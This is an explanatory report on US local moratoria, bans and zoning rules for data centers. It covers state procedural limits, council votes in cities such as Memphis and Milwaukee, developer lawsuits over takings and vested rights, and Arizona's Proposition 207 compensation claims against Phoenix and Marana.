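**California.** An urgency moratorium initially lasts only 45 days. After notice and a hearing, the council can extend it by 10 months and 15 days, and later by another year, for a total of about two years. Alternatively, it can hold a hearing before the first vote and then extend the moratorium once, by 22 months and 15 days, for the same total. Every extension again needs a four-fifths vote of the council. Ten days before each expiry, the council has to issue a written report on what it has done about the problem. It can't gain more time by adopting a new urgency moratorium unless the new one responds to different circumstances.

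San Jose adopted its temporary ban on November 17, and Menconi describes it as a response to growing public pressure. If the city used the urgency statute, the first 45 days end on January 1, 2027. Few cities could write data center standards in that time, so the early deadline mainly forces the council to hold a hearing and assemble a large majority again.

In Minnesota, a city can adopt an interim ordinance only if it is conducting or has authorized a study, has held or scheduled a hearing on new planning rules, or has annexed land that has no planning rules. The pause can last up to a year from the ordinance's effective date (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Minnesota Statutes 2023*, 2023). *2013 Minnesota Statutes* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2013) allows extensions only of up to 120 days when a required outside review or legal process runs late, or up to a year if the city has no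 comprehensive plan. Minneapolis has a plan, so it can't use the longer extension. Counties have a separate emergency power to adopt a one-year pause and renew it for another year (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Interim Zoning*).

The Minneapolis council approved its pause on data center development on June 25, 2026 (Longworth, 2026). The proposal covered "new, re-established or expanded" data centers while staff studied zoning, permits and development standards (Daily Planet DC, 2026).

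Texas has some of the strictest rules, and it tightened them in 2025. To adopt a 90-day pause, the city council in Denton, north of Dallas, would have to give at least 30 days' notice of a first hearing, wait at least another 30 days for a second, and then read the ordinance twice, at least 28 days apart. Even if the first reading took place on the day of the second hearing, the process would take at least 88 days, almost as long as the pause itself. The pause would need six of the council's seven votes on the final reading.

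Under the current Texas statute, a city that pauses commercial development for reasons other than a shortage of essential public facilities also has to provide evidence that its existing rules can't prevent the harm the pause addresses. It has to set out where the pause applies, which types of property it covers and what new rules should achieve. Extending the pause requires another hearing and findings of reasonable progress, and the total length, including extensions, can't exceed 180 days. The city then has to wait two years before adopting another pause that addresses the same harm, type of property or area.

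Until September 2025, a Texas city could start a temporary moratorium on the fifth business day after publishing notice. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2559* (2025) removed that power. It also applied a 90-day limit, which had covered only certain moratoria on commercial property, to every moratorium under this part of the law. The statute protects projects already in progress and zoning applications filed before a moratorium takes effect, so a developer who sees the first notice has nearly three months to file and avoid the pause.

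A home rule city may be able to avoid these limits by arguing that its general powers let it pause data centers on land zoned for heavy industry. The statute applies only to moratoria on residential and commercial property, and the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3461*, the 2005 act that defined the terms, excludes such land from "commercial property." A developer would contest that argument, and many data centers would seek sites in other zones anyway.

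North Carolina limits a moratorium to the time reasonably needed to deal with the problem, with no fixed maximum, under section 160D-107 of its General Statutes. The ordinance has to describe the problem, explain why alternatives wouldn't work, identify the approvals it suspends, justify its end date, and give a schedule of what the city will do in the meantime. The city can renew the pause only if it has taken all the reasonable steps it promised and new facts justify more time. This is a better test than a fixed number of days, at least on paper, because a city that does nothing can't get an extension.

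In North Carolina, a moratorium of 60 days or less needs a hearing with at least seven days' notice, while a longer one must follow the fuller notice procedure for zoning changes. That may explain why Durham chose exactly 60 days in May. Charlotte's council voted unanimously for 150 days in June, according to Ramsey's *Charlotte halts new data center construction, joining growing group in NC*. The Real Deal's *Charlotte giving red light to data center projects for 150 days* (2026) reports that the city's pause exempts developments with valid building permits and complete applications. State law protects many such projects regardless.

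Florida, Oregon and Washington have rules of their own.

### Eight cities compared

The table shows a proposal for Raleigh and the state's requirements for Denton. The other rows show what councils adopted in 2026.

| City | Date | Vote | Length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte, N.C. | June | Unanimous | 150 days, extendable | New data centers, except projects already far enough along |
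| Minneapolis, Minn. | June 25 | Approved | Up to one year under state law | New, re-established or expanded data centers |
| Raleigh, N.C. | Hearing on October 6 | Simple majority needed | Six months proposed | Approvals for major data centers |
| Milwaukee, Wis. | October 13 | 13-0 | One year, or until permanent rules | New or expanded data centers of any size, with one route left open |
| Memphis, Tenn. | October 20 | 7-5 | 135 days | Approvals for data centers |
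| Salt Lake City, Utah | November 17 | Unanimous | 180 days | All new data centers in the city |
| San Jose, Calif. | November 17 | Approved; nine of 11 votes needed under the urgency statute | 45 days at first under that statute | Data center projects |
| Denton, Texas | At least 88 days after first notice | Six of seven votes needed | 90 days, extendable to 180 | Property types and areas that the ordinance names |

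Milwaukee's pause, which looks like the broadest in the table, deliberately leaves developers a way to seek approval. They can still request a "detailed planned development," a zoning change written for one site, which requires public hearings and approval from both the City Plan Commission and the Common Council. The pause therefore stops by-right data centers but still lets the city approve individual projects. Jannene (2026), in *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium*, adds that state law allows a six-month extension.

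Local conditions also explain the decision to cover data centers of any size. An earlier proposal for regulating data centers had a threshold of 20,000 square feet. A developer then proposed a 19,000-square-foot data center as part of a project at a vacant Walmart, and dropped it after sustained opposition. Milwaukee's planning manager doesn't expect hyperscale campuses in the city because it has little available land, so a pause limited to the largest sites might not have covered any projects.

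### The Memphis vote of October 20

In August, council member JB Smiley Jr. proposed a pause in Memphis, where Elon Musk's AI company already ran large data centers. Blackmore (2026), in *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk’s Data Center Boom*, attributes the proposal to the surprise announcement of a fourth data center. The ordinance would have blocked building permits and site plans for new data centers while the city wrote rules for its development code (Hardiman, *Council committee passes data center pause*). It would not have affected existing sites (Wittenberg, 2026, *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk’s xAI calls ‘home’*).

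The ordinance needed three readings. It cleared the first on August 18, though council member Janika White had asked in committee whether it could expose the city to lawsuits, the Memphis Flyer reported. Opposition was growing by the second reading on September 1. Two members had proposed regulatory frameworks for data centers, and others were using procedural moves to delay them, according to The Daily Memphian (2026). A meeting in early October led to protests, calls to police and a fistfight at City Hall.

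On October 20, the longer pause failed on a 6-6 tie and the 135-day pause passed 7-5. Neither would have passed under Texas' three-fourths rule, which would require 10 votes from a 13-member body, or California's four-fifths rule, which would require 11.

News reports differ on how long the pause that Memphis rejected would have lasted. *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* (CBS News, 2026) and *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (BDC Network, 2026) give one year. *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development* (Gainor and Reiss, CNN, 2026) and *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review* (West Kentucky Star) give 18 months. The 18-month figure is somewhat more likely, because it probably came from a later amendment, whereas reporters could easily have carried the one-year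 figure forward from the August draft. Confirming the length would require the text put to the vote on October 20.

If the 135-day moratorium began on the night of the vote, it ends on March 4, 2027. The moratorium took 63 days from first reading to final vote. If permanent rules take as long, the city has about ten weeks to write them before their first reading, although it can build on the frameworks proposed in September. Council member Rhonda Logan told the meeting that land use was the only thing the council could control. She said Musk had been able to build in Memphis because the land he bought already had industrial zoning.

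## When a pause can be challenged in court

By August 2026, developers had sued over pauses in Nashville and in Texas, North Carolina and California. They have done best with arguments based on state law. A California judge struck down a pause because the county hadn't shown an immediate threat, and a North Carolina judge exempted a project whose developer claimed vested rights. Developers often seek larger damages under the US Constitution, but those claims are much harder to win.

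| Locality | Developer | Measure | Main argument | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill County, Texas | RCM Hill | Pause | County had no authority | County rescinded the pause in June |
| Imperial County, Calif. | Developer of a nearly 1-million-square-foot complex | Emergency pause | No immediate threat | Judge struck down the pause in September |
| Chatham County, N.C. | Eco TIP West | One-year pause | Vested rights | Judge exempted the project in September |
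| Nashville, Tenn. | DC Blox | Pause until December 1 | Vested rights, unequal treatment | Zoning board found no vested rights on December 3 |
| Gibraltar, Mich. | Raeden and Cal Realty | One-year pause | City singled out the project | Developers sued in August |
| DeKalb County, Ga. | A landowning company | Pause | County had promised approval | Company sued for $30 million by August |
| Monroe, N.J. | Hexa Builders | Permanent ban | 20 constitutional and state claims | Township sought dismissal in July |
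| Andover, N.J. | National Land Developers | Permanent ban | Ban replaced new standards within days | Developer sued in July |
| Trenton, Ohio | Prologis | Permanent ban above 25 MW | Vested rights | Developer sued on November 12 |

### Authority and procedure

A court can strike down a pause, regardless of whether it is fair, if the local government had no power to adopt it or skipped a required step. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) describes lack of authority as perhaps the strongest argument against pauses by Texas counties, which generally can't zone land as cities can.

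In May 2026, Hill County became the first Texas county to adopt a pause. RCM Hill, which had contracts to buy more than 800 acres there, sued for $100 million. Its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) accused the officials who voted for the pause of exceeding their powers and violating their oaths of office. The commissioners rescinded the pause two weeks after adopting it and replaced it with a checklist for developers. According to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, RCM Hill then dropped its suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. County Judge Shane Brassell told the Texas Tribune's Goldenstein that he still considered the pause a success, because some of the less desirable projects had left.

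Many other Texas counties have the same problem. *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county* (Martinez, Tauber and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 248 planned data centers in the state, nearly half of them outside city limits. Counties can still win narrower disputes. In July a judge dismissed a suit against Hood County by developers who argued that their concept plan had been approved automatically, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026).

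Pennsylvania has an unusual rule that the power to zone doesn't necessarily include the power to suspend zoning. The state's supreme court held this in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. A municipality there can instead declare its own zoning ordinance defective and take 180 days to fix it, during which landowners can't use that defect to win approval for a project. Louisiana courts, by contrast, have accepted general powers over health and safety as a basis for moratoria.

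Imperial County had the power to adopt a pause, but it used California's emergency procedure without enough evidence of a current and immediate threat. Huntington Park lost its 2019 charter school case over the same requirement. Imperial County is working on a new moratorium to address the court's concerns (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). The data center's developer can't start building in the meantime, because a judge found in a separate ruling that county officials had illegally shielded the project from state environmental review (Suzuki, 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*).

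A pause can also end early without a lawsuit. In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney declared a 12-month pause invalid less than two months after the county board approved it. *Data center moratorium declared invalid* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the declaration let the county resume work on a $5 billion proposal from the company Hut 8.

### When a pause becomes a regulatory taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulatory taking occurs when a rule restricts land so severely that the government has to pay even though the owner keeps the land. A city that loses a takings case can keep its restriction if it pays the owner.

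Courts decide most of these cases using three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let New York block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal without compensating the owner. The factors are how much value the owner has lost, how far the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action, including whether the rule applies broadly or burdens a single owner. Courts give these factors no fixed weights, and owners usually lose. In a 1993 case, the Court cited earlier decisions that denied compensation to owners who had lost 75 percent and 92.5 percent of their property's value.

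*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) set a rule that favors owners much more, but it rarely applies. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before a state law barred him from building houses on them. The Court held that a regulation removing all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, whatever its purpose, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. A data center pause seldom removes all such use, since the owner can usually still farm the land or build a warehouse.

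In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the agency had stopped almost all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. Landowners argued that the *Lucas* rule applied because they had lost all use of their land for those months. The Court refused, 6-3, to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property. It reasoned that the land would regain value once the ban ended, so the moratorium wasn't automatically a taking, and courts should apply the *Penn Central* factors to such cases.

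Developers struggle under those factors because a pause can reduce a site's value far less than a permanent ban would. Suppose a site is worth $40 million to a data center developer but only $15 million as warehouse land. A permanent ban would cut its value by 62.5 percent. If the city allows the project after a one-year pause, the pause only delays the $40 million. At a discount rate of 8 percent, $40 million a year from now is worth about $37 million today, a loss of 7 percent. For a 32-month pause, the loss would be about 19 percent. The loss could be much larger if the delay made the project lose its grid connection. RCM Hill made a similar argument in Texas.

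*Tahoe-Sierra* doesn't protect every long pause. The Court suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, and it left open whether a series of rolling moratoria could amount to a permanent taking. The trial court's findings had ruled out bad faith by the Tahoe agency, but a city that keeps renewing its pause without doing the promised study would find it harder to rebut a claim of bad faith. According to Columbia Law School, Harvey County, Kansas, adopted a pause in January 2026 that lasts through the end of 2028, which is more than 35 months and longer than the one at Lake Tahoe.

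Columbia Law School recommends short pauses that apply only to future applications, with hardship exemptions for owners who might otherwise lose all use of their land. (Arizona requires compensation for much smaller losses.)

### Due process and equal protection

The Fourteenth Amendment bars local governments from depriving anyone of property without due process of law and requires them to give everyone equal protection of the laws. When an ordinary land use rule is challenged on either ground, courts usually ask whether it is rationally related to a legitimate public purpose. Limiting noise and protecting the water supply easily qualify. A pause that applies generally also doesn't require a separate hearing for each affected owner.

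A developer making a due process claim must also identify a property right that the government interfered with, and hoping for a permit isn't enough. DC Blox, which wants to build next to the Nashville Zoo, sued over the city's pause. A federal judge dismissed the suit in October, partly because the company was inconsistent about the type of property interest it was claiming, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied* (Byrom, 2026) reports that the judge also refused to block the pause while the case continued but gave DC Blox 21 days to refile.

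A developer bringing an equal protection claim usually needs to point to a similar project that the city treated better. DC Blox alleges that Nashville put the company's permits on hold while it kept processing another data center's pending application, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). If the two projects were at the same stage, the city would need a reason for treating them differently.

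Developers who want to build a 100 MW data center on a former steelworks in Gibraltar, Michigan, also allege unfair treatment, saying the city's moratorium singles out their application. Allnutt (2026), in *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*, cites a legal expert who said that moratoria typically hold up in court and that the suit may be a way to get the city to negotiate. The law firm Vorys, writing for developers and investors, thinks many moratoria may be vulnerable. Both could be right if the expert had properly adopted moratoria in mind and Vorys was looking for procedural mistakes.

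### Vested rights in two states

A developer with vested rights can proceed with a project despite a pause, even if the pause is otherwise valid. In Washington State, those rights vest on the day the developer files a complete building permit application. California normally requires a permit, plus substantial work and spending in good-faith reliance on it. In the leading California case, *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), the developer had spent more than $2 million but had no vested right to build because it had no building permit.

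Suppose that in February a developer buys industrial land for $20 million in a zone that allows a 100 MW data center by right. The developer spends $3 million on engineering and files a complete building permit application on March 1. On May 1 the city adopts a one-year pause and starts work on a rule that would require 1,000 feet between a data center and the nearest home. The site is too small to comply.

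In Washington, the project vested on March 1, so the city has to review it under the old rules. In California, the developer has spent $23 million but has no vested right. The developer has to wait for the pause to end, and the new rule could then prevent the project.

If the California city had issued the building permit on April 1 and the developer had spent $5 million on foundations before the pause, the developer would have a strong claim to finish the project. If the city had issued the permit on April 29 and the site was still empty on May 1, the developer would probably have no vested right. A California developer can reduce this risk by negotiating a development agreement, a contract in which the city freezes its rules for the project.

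Washington's rule is easier to apply but encourages developers to file early. California's gives the city more time to change its mind, but also lets it stop projects on which developers have already spent a lot of money.

Actual cases don't always fit either rule neatly. Eco TIP West, which planned a 750 MW data center in Chatham County, North Carolina, says it spent more than $11 million after the county issued a zoning permit confirming that the use was allowed by right. Chatham County's *Data Center Moratorium* says the county adopted its pause on February 11, 2026, to study impacts and standards before permitting any projects. Eco TIP's *Complaint* (2026) relies partly on North Carolina's "permit choice" law, which lets an applicant choose between the old and new rules if the rules change while an application is pending. North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center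 moratorium* (2026) reports that the company also asked for damages and legal fees.

Eco TIP won in September, but the ruling's effect on other projects is less clear. Law360's headline, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*, describes an exemption for one developer, but according to the article's summary, the judge rejected the moratorium.

In Nashville, the dispute is about what counts as an application. Joel Hargis, the city's zoning administrator, received DC Blox's floor plans on July 17, four days before the pause began. He classified the project as a warehouse, which the site's zoning allowed, and argued that Tennessee law required the city to apply the rules in effect when the plans were filed. Council member Courtney Johnston objected that this reasoning would let a developer call any drawing a site plan, according to Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium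 Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026). She and the nearby Nashville Zoo appealed his decision. Focal News' *Metro Zoning Board Rejects DC BLOX Data Center Near Nashville Zoo* (2026) reports that the zoning board ruled on December 3 that DC Blox had no vested rights. The project is therefore blocked for now by the city's new rules, which don't allow a data center on the site.

A developer without a permit may argue that officials misled it. The company suing DeKalb County, Georgia, says the county had promised it could build a data center on its land, according to WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026). Informal assurances are usually much weaker evidence of a vested right than a permit.

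### State laws that override or strengthen local control

A pause that satisfies all of these tests can still fail if a state law overrides it. The clearest example is a 2025 West Virginia law that blocks local ordinances from limiting, in any way, the construction or operation of a "high impact data center project." New Hampshire was considering a less restrictive bill in 2026, Columbia Law School reports, even though existing state law expressly lets towns adopt moratoria.

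A Michigan bill would give communities more bargaining power by blocking local site plan approvals and utility connections until a data center operator signs a binding community benefit agreement on matters such as water use, local hiring and infrastructure costs. At least six other states considered similar requirements in 2026, according to WilmerHale. In New York, both chambers passed a one-year halt on permits for data centers above 20 MW. Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it and instead issued her narrower order, which covers data centers of 50 MW or more.

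A governor's policy doesn't by itself preempt local law. In May, New Jersey Governor Mikie Sherrill announced a plan to regulate data centers. More than two dozen municipalities in the state have restricted or banned them. The bans conflict with her preferred approach, but a developer would need a statute or a court ruling to override them.

WilmerHale also expects claims that federal energy law or the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce overrides local pauses. Those claims look harder to win, because a construction pause doesn't set wholesale power prices and normally treats local and out-of-state developers alike.

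### Why a permanent ban is harder to defend

A city defending a pause can argue that it needs time to study data centers and that owners may be able to build later. It can't make either argument for a permanent ban. A pause may also end before a court rules on it, as Nashville's did on December 1, while a ban remains open to challenge.

Some states restrict local bans on lawful land uses. Michigan's zoning law prohibits a locality from completely excluding a land use with a demonstrated need in the area, unless the use is unlawful or the locality has no suitable place for it. Pennsylvania courts generally expect each municipality to allow every legitimate use somewhere, and a municipality that excludes one entirely must justify the exclusion. This rule and the *Naylor* decision together leave a Pennsylvania municipality little choice but to decide where data centers can go and on what conditions.

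Even then, the new rules may not apply to pending projects. Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, adopted data center zoning in October 2026, but its planning commission approved a project under the old ordinance in November because the developer had applied before the change. Giella (2026) reports in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* that the builders were still trying to meet as many of the new requirements as they could.

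Monroe Township, New Jersey, faces the largest damages claim of any locality in the table. In 2025 it permitted data centers on a redevelopment site. In early 2026 its planning board drafted standards for noise, water use and other impacts, but the township council pulled them from its agenda and banned data centers in every zoning district instead. McKillop (2026), in *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit*, describes this kind of reversal as the weakness that Hexa Builders targeted in Monroe's ban and National Land Developers targeted in Andover's. A township has more trouble justifying a total ban if it has just drafted standards that would control the harms.

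Hexa wants more than $300 million for losing the use of its site as a data center. It argues, among other things, that banning facilities for electronic communication burdens speech in violation of the First Amendment. The township says it regulates buildings, not speech, and that Hexa hasn't identified a similar developer the township treated better. Under the ban, even applying for approval of a data center is a violation, which is hard to justify as a land use rule.

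Timing could matter more than any of the constitutional claims. On April 8, the same day the township introduced its ban, Hexa applied to turn an approved warehouse into a data center. New Jersey generally applies the rules in force when a developer submits a complete application, but the planning board found Hexa's incomplete. The township argues that the application lacked a required certificate from the agency that oversees the Pinelands, a protected region. If the court agrees, seven of Hexa's 20 claims could fail.

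In Trenton, Ohio, the developer has a much stronger claim to vested rights. The city issued Prologis a zoning certificate for a 250 MW campus in December 2025, and the company says it has invested more than $42 million. In November 2026, about 80 percent of voters approved a charter amendment banning data centers above 25 MW. Prologis argues that Ohio protects developers who have valid permits and have spent heavily in reliance on them. Even if it wins on that ground, the ban could apply to later projects. Lawyers for residents have demanded that the city revoke the certificate, so Trenton could face a second lawsuit if it refuses.

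## Arizona's Proposition 207 and the cost of restricting land

Arizonans passed Proposition 207, the Private Property Rights Protection Act, in 2006 with about 65 percent of the vote. Under the law, a government that adopts a new zoning rule may have to pay landowners for all the money they lose because of it. In most states, landowners have to absorb such losses themselves. Eleven landowners have used the law to demand about $753 million from Phoenix over the data center rules the city adopted in 2025. Instead of paying, Phoenix has exempted at least three of them from the main requirement.

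### What triggers payment

The campaign for the measure was mostly about eminent domain, the government's power to take land outright. A year earlier, in *Kelo v. City of New London*, the US Supreme Court had let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private development. *Proposition 207* (2006), a page of the Arizona Secretary of State's voter guide, includes the measure's list of eight abuses. Seven involve eminent domain, and only the last involves regulation.

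Proposition 207's provision on regulation is now section 12-1134 of the Arizona Revised Statutes. A government owes a landowner compensation if it enacts a land use law that lowers the land's market value by reducing the owner's existing rights to use, divide, sell or possess it. A "land use law" can be a state statute or a local ordinance or resolution.

The claimant must have owned the land before the government enacted the law. A developer with only a contract to buy can't claim. RCM Hill, for example, sued Hill County, Texas, over land it had agreed to buy, but under Arizona's law only the sellers could have claimed. The owner must also have already had the right to build a data center. If the old rules required a rezoning first, the owner had no such right for stricter rules to take away. Landowners therefore try to show that the old rules allowed data centers by right.

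The compensation equals the fall in the land's market value on the day the government enacts the law. Suppose again that a site is worth $40 million to a data center developer and $15 million as warehouse land. A city that bans data centers there would owe $25 million. If the city instead required a council vote, with a 50 percent chance of approval and $2 million in application costs, buyers might pay about $25.5 million for the land, and the city would owe $14.5 million. A federal court applying the *Penn Central* factors would probably award nothing for either loss, but Proposition 207 sets no minimum loss for compensation.

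To make a claim, an owner sends the government a written demand for a specific amount. The owner doesn't have to apply for a permit or an exception first. The government then has 90 days to agree on a payment, amend or repeal the law, or issue a binding waiver, a promise not to enforce the law on that parcel. If the law still applies to the land after that, the owner can sue. Owners must bring claims within three years of the date the law took effect or first applied to the parcel, whichever is later. They can therefore bring claims over Phoenix's July 2025 rules until at least mid-2028.

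The act also limits the financial risk of claiming a large sum. A court may order the government to pay the legal fees of an owner who wins, but an owner who loses never has to pay the government's. The amounts in the Phoenix claims are therefore probably closer to starting points for negotiation than to estimates of lost property value.

### The health and safety exemption

The act exempts seven kinds of law, including those that federal law requires and those that don't directly regulate an owner's land. The exemption that matters most for data centers covers limits on land use that protect public health and safety, such as fire codes, traffic control and pollution control. The government has to prove that an exemption applies.

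The leading case, *Sedona Grand v. City of Sedona* (2012), is about vacation rentals. Sedona, a tourist town in northern Arizona, banned owners from renting out homes for less than 30 days and declared that the ban protected health and safety. The Arizona Court of Appeals held that the city needed more than this declaration; it needed evidence that protecting health and safety was the ordinance's principal purpose.

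By that standard, some data center rules look much easier to defend than others. Limits on generator exhaust are pollution control, and rules about battery fires belong with fire codes. Night-time noise limits probably qualify too. Lowering power bills and saving industrial land for employers with more jobs are harder to justify as health or safety measures. A ban is also harder to defend than a rule that sets limits, because it stops a quiet, air-cooled data center as well as a loud one.

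Cities seem to have written their rules with the health and safety exemption in mind. Phoenix used the phrase eight times in its announcement of the 2025 rules, including the headline. Tucson gave the same purpose when its council started work on data center zoning a month later. After *Sedona Grand*, citing health and safety helps a city only if it has evidence to support the claim.

Despite the exemption, Tucson's council stopped short of a citywide data center ban because it feared claims under Proposition 207, according to AZBEX's *Tucson council approves major data center restrictions*. Since August 2026, a data center larger than 25,000 square feet or 20 megawatts has needed the same kind of site-specific zoning as a power plant. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council approves regulations on large scale data centers* (2026) reports that most of the residents who spoke wanted a ban and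 argued that the required half-mile distance wouldn't protect them from noise and heat. Owners who could previously build by right may still file claims over the stricter zoning, but each claim should be smaller than under a ban because the owner keeps some chance of approval.

### Eleven claims against Phoenix

Until July 2025, Phoenix had no zoning rules specifically for data centers, which the city said had once been about the size of an office or a telecommunications building. On July 2, the council voted unanimously for new rules, according to ABC15's *Phoenix adopts data center regulations, sets noise limits and zoning requirements*. A data center now needs a special permit, the city's version of a conditional use permit, which requires a council vote. Planning director Josh Bednarek said the city was planning for data centers rather than banning them. The council exempted projects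 that already had an approved site plan.

Nearly all of the 11 landowners who filed claims say they could previously have built a data center by right and now face a costly process that could end in denial. AZBEX, an Arizona construction news service, listed their demands in March 2026.

| Owner | Demand | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Dairy 51.8 | $155.4 million | Pending in March 2026 |
| Property Reserve Arizona | $130.8 million | Pending in March 2026 |
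| Sheely family | $112.8 million | Council approved a waiver on January 21, 2026 |
| Scannell Properties #598 | $75.5 million | Pending in March 2026 |
| Aligned Data Centers | $75.4 million | Council approved a waiver on March 25, 2026 |
| West Buckeye Rd LP | $54 million | Owner sued; case pending in March 2026 |
| SI PHX02A | $53.6 million | Pending in March 2026 |
| VP LB & 202 | $44.6 million | Owner, apparently Vintage Partners, now plans housing |
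| Jeff Gordon and Envision Elliot | $23.3 million | Pending in March 2026 |
| CMB III | $17.2 million | City staff backed a rezoning that allows data center expansion |
| LKY Real Estate Fund IV | $10 million | City had granted a waiver by March 2026 |

The council considered more data center waivers on July 1, according to Govly's *Phoenix City Council Formal Meeting July 1, 2026* (2026), so it may have settled some of the claims pending in March. Paying all 11 claims in full would cost Phoenix about $450 per resident, and the money would come from the general fund.

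West Buckeye Rd LP was the only claimant that had sued by March. It owns 70 acres at Buckeye Road and 99th Avenue and says the rules lowered their value by more than $54 million, or about $770,000 an acre. According to its complaint, the city offered to negotiate in October 2025, and the company sent more details in November but received neither a payment nor a waiver.

The company also estimates that meeting the new standards would cost at least $9 million, which could help the city. If spending $9 million would make a data center acceptable, the city can argue that the owner has lost that amount plus something for the risk of refusal. To justify $54 million, the company would have to show that buyers now see almost no chance of approval, or that meeting the standards would cost far more than $9 million.

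The other claims help show whether $770,000 an acre is reasonable. Vintage Partners is claiming about $710,000 an acre for its 63 acres. Dairy 51.8 appears, from its name, to own 51.8 acres. If so, it is claiming exactly $3 million an acre. Its land may have much better access to power, but such a round number looks more like a negotiating position than an appraisal.

### What a waiver gives up

A City of Scottsdale presentation on the law explains that two different documents are called waivers. In one, an owner waives a future claim, for example when asking the city for a rezoning. In the other, a government waives enforcement of a rule after an owner demands compensation, as Phoenix has done.

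Aligned Data Centers planned to turn a vacant office park in north Phoenix into a data center campus, according to ABC15's *Phoenix negotiates with developers after data center zoning rules trigger claims*. The company sent its demand on October 13, 2025, so it could have sued from mid-January, but it negotiated instead. The council approved a revised waiver in March, according to the City of Phoenix's *City Council Formal Meeting Results* (2026).

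The draft that the City of Phoenix (2026) published before the vote exempts the site from the special permit but keeps many of the protections. Noise at the nearest residential property line generally can't exceed 55 decibels by day or 45 at night. Aligned can run its generators only during outages and for testing and maintenance, and it can't build a permanent power plant. It must give the fire department building plans and training, and it must sign a final agreement with its electric utility before the city approves its final site plan.

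With the waiver, the city gives up its power to refuse a data center because of its location, which the council could do under a special permit even if the project met every technical standard. Aligned now needs only to satisfy the conditions. The waiver runs with the land, so future owners inherit it.

The Sheely waiver took longer. The council postponed it three times before adding a statement that the waiver neither approved nor denied on-site power generation, which would need its own review, according to tldrgov's copy of the meeting record, *City Council Formal Meeting* (2026).

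These three waivers resolved about $198 million in claims without any payment. But most owners who file claims want to build data centers or sell to someone who does, so the waivers remove the special permit requirement from the sites where it would have mattered most. The requirement still applies to the rest of the city. Anyone who bought land after the rules passed has no new claim, which should make speculative purchases less attractive.

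The waivers could also weaken the city's position in court. Phoenix argues in the draft that the special permit exists to protect health and safety and that Proposition 207 doesn't apply to laws with that purpose. If the city can protect health and safety through conditions in a waiver, a landowner can ask why the city needs the permit. Phoenix can answer that its staff reviewed Aligned's site in detail before recommending the waiver, and that this review did much of what a permit process would have done.

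Oregon had a similar experience on a much larger scale. Its voters passed a compensation law in 2004. Governments there mostly waived their rules because they couldn't afford to pay, and voters narrowed the law in 2007.

Phoenix reached a different kind of deal with Vintage Partners. The company had bought its site from the state transportation department and considered the power lines and neighboring substation ideal for a data center. Murphy reports in AZBEX that council members and staff asked the company to consider other uses, and that it now wants to build 1,000 homes with shops and restaurants. The city also asked it to drop its claim, according to Hoodline's *Scottsdale builder yanks plug on Laveen data hub* (2026). The new plan needs a rezoning, so the city can offset some of the lost value by allowing dense housing, if homes there are worth enough.

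Proposition 207 compensates people for restrictions on their own land, but it doesn't compensate homeowners when the city allows a data center next door. Residents of Ahwatukee, in southern Phoenix, have filed an $11 million claim on other grounds. The Phoenix Focal's *Ahwatukee Residents File $11M Claim to Halt 1M-Square-Foot Data Center* (2026) reports that they accuse the city of wrongly exempting a Menlo Digital project from the 2025 rules. Phoenix could therefore face claims whether or not it applies its rules to a project.

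### Marana's proposed settlement

Marana, a town northwest of Tucson, adopted its data center rules in December 2024. On July 30, 2026, TMR Investors, the majority owner of a roughly 1,780-acre development area, demanded $350 million from the town. *Marana council delays vote on data center zoning exception* (Cree, 2026) calls the demand a lawsuit, but *Marana council ties 3-3 on letting a developer skip data center rezoning* (Tucson Daily Brief, 2026) describes it as a claim, the step before a suit. The 90-day waiting period after the claim ended in late October, so TMR can now sue.

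The council is considering a waiver that would let TMR build a data center on up to 93.17 acres, all the industrial land the area's plan allows, without a rezoning or the public hearings that go with it. If the whole loss TMR claims falls on those acres, it comes to about $3.8 million an acre, nearly five times West Buckeye's figure. Council member Jackie McGuire called the claim weak and said the amount was nowhere near those in Phoenix.

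Most of the town's rules on noise, power, water and design would become terms of the agreement. TMR would drop its claim whether or not anyone builds a data center. It would pay $4 million for public projects and give about 15 acres to a veterans' cemetery only if someone does build one.

Water is the weakest part of the deal for the town. The agreement wouldn't cap how much groundwater the data center pumps. The operator would have to make up for the pumping each year, but could do so by paying $600 per acre-foot (about 326,000 gallons), with annual increases. At that price, pumping 100 million gallons a year would cost about $184,000, which is too little to make a large operator use less. Council member Patrick Cavanaugh worried about fragile wells nearby, because many residents there have lower incomes and couldn't easily replace one.

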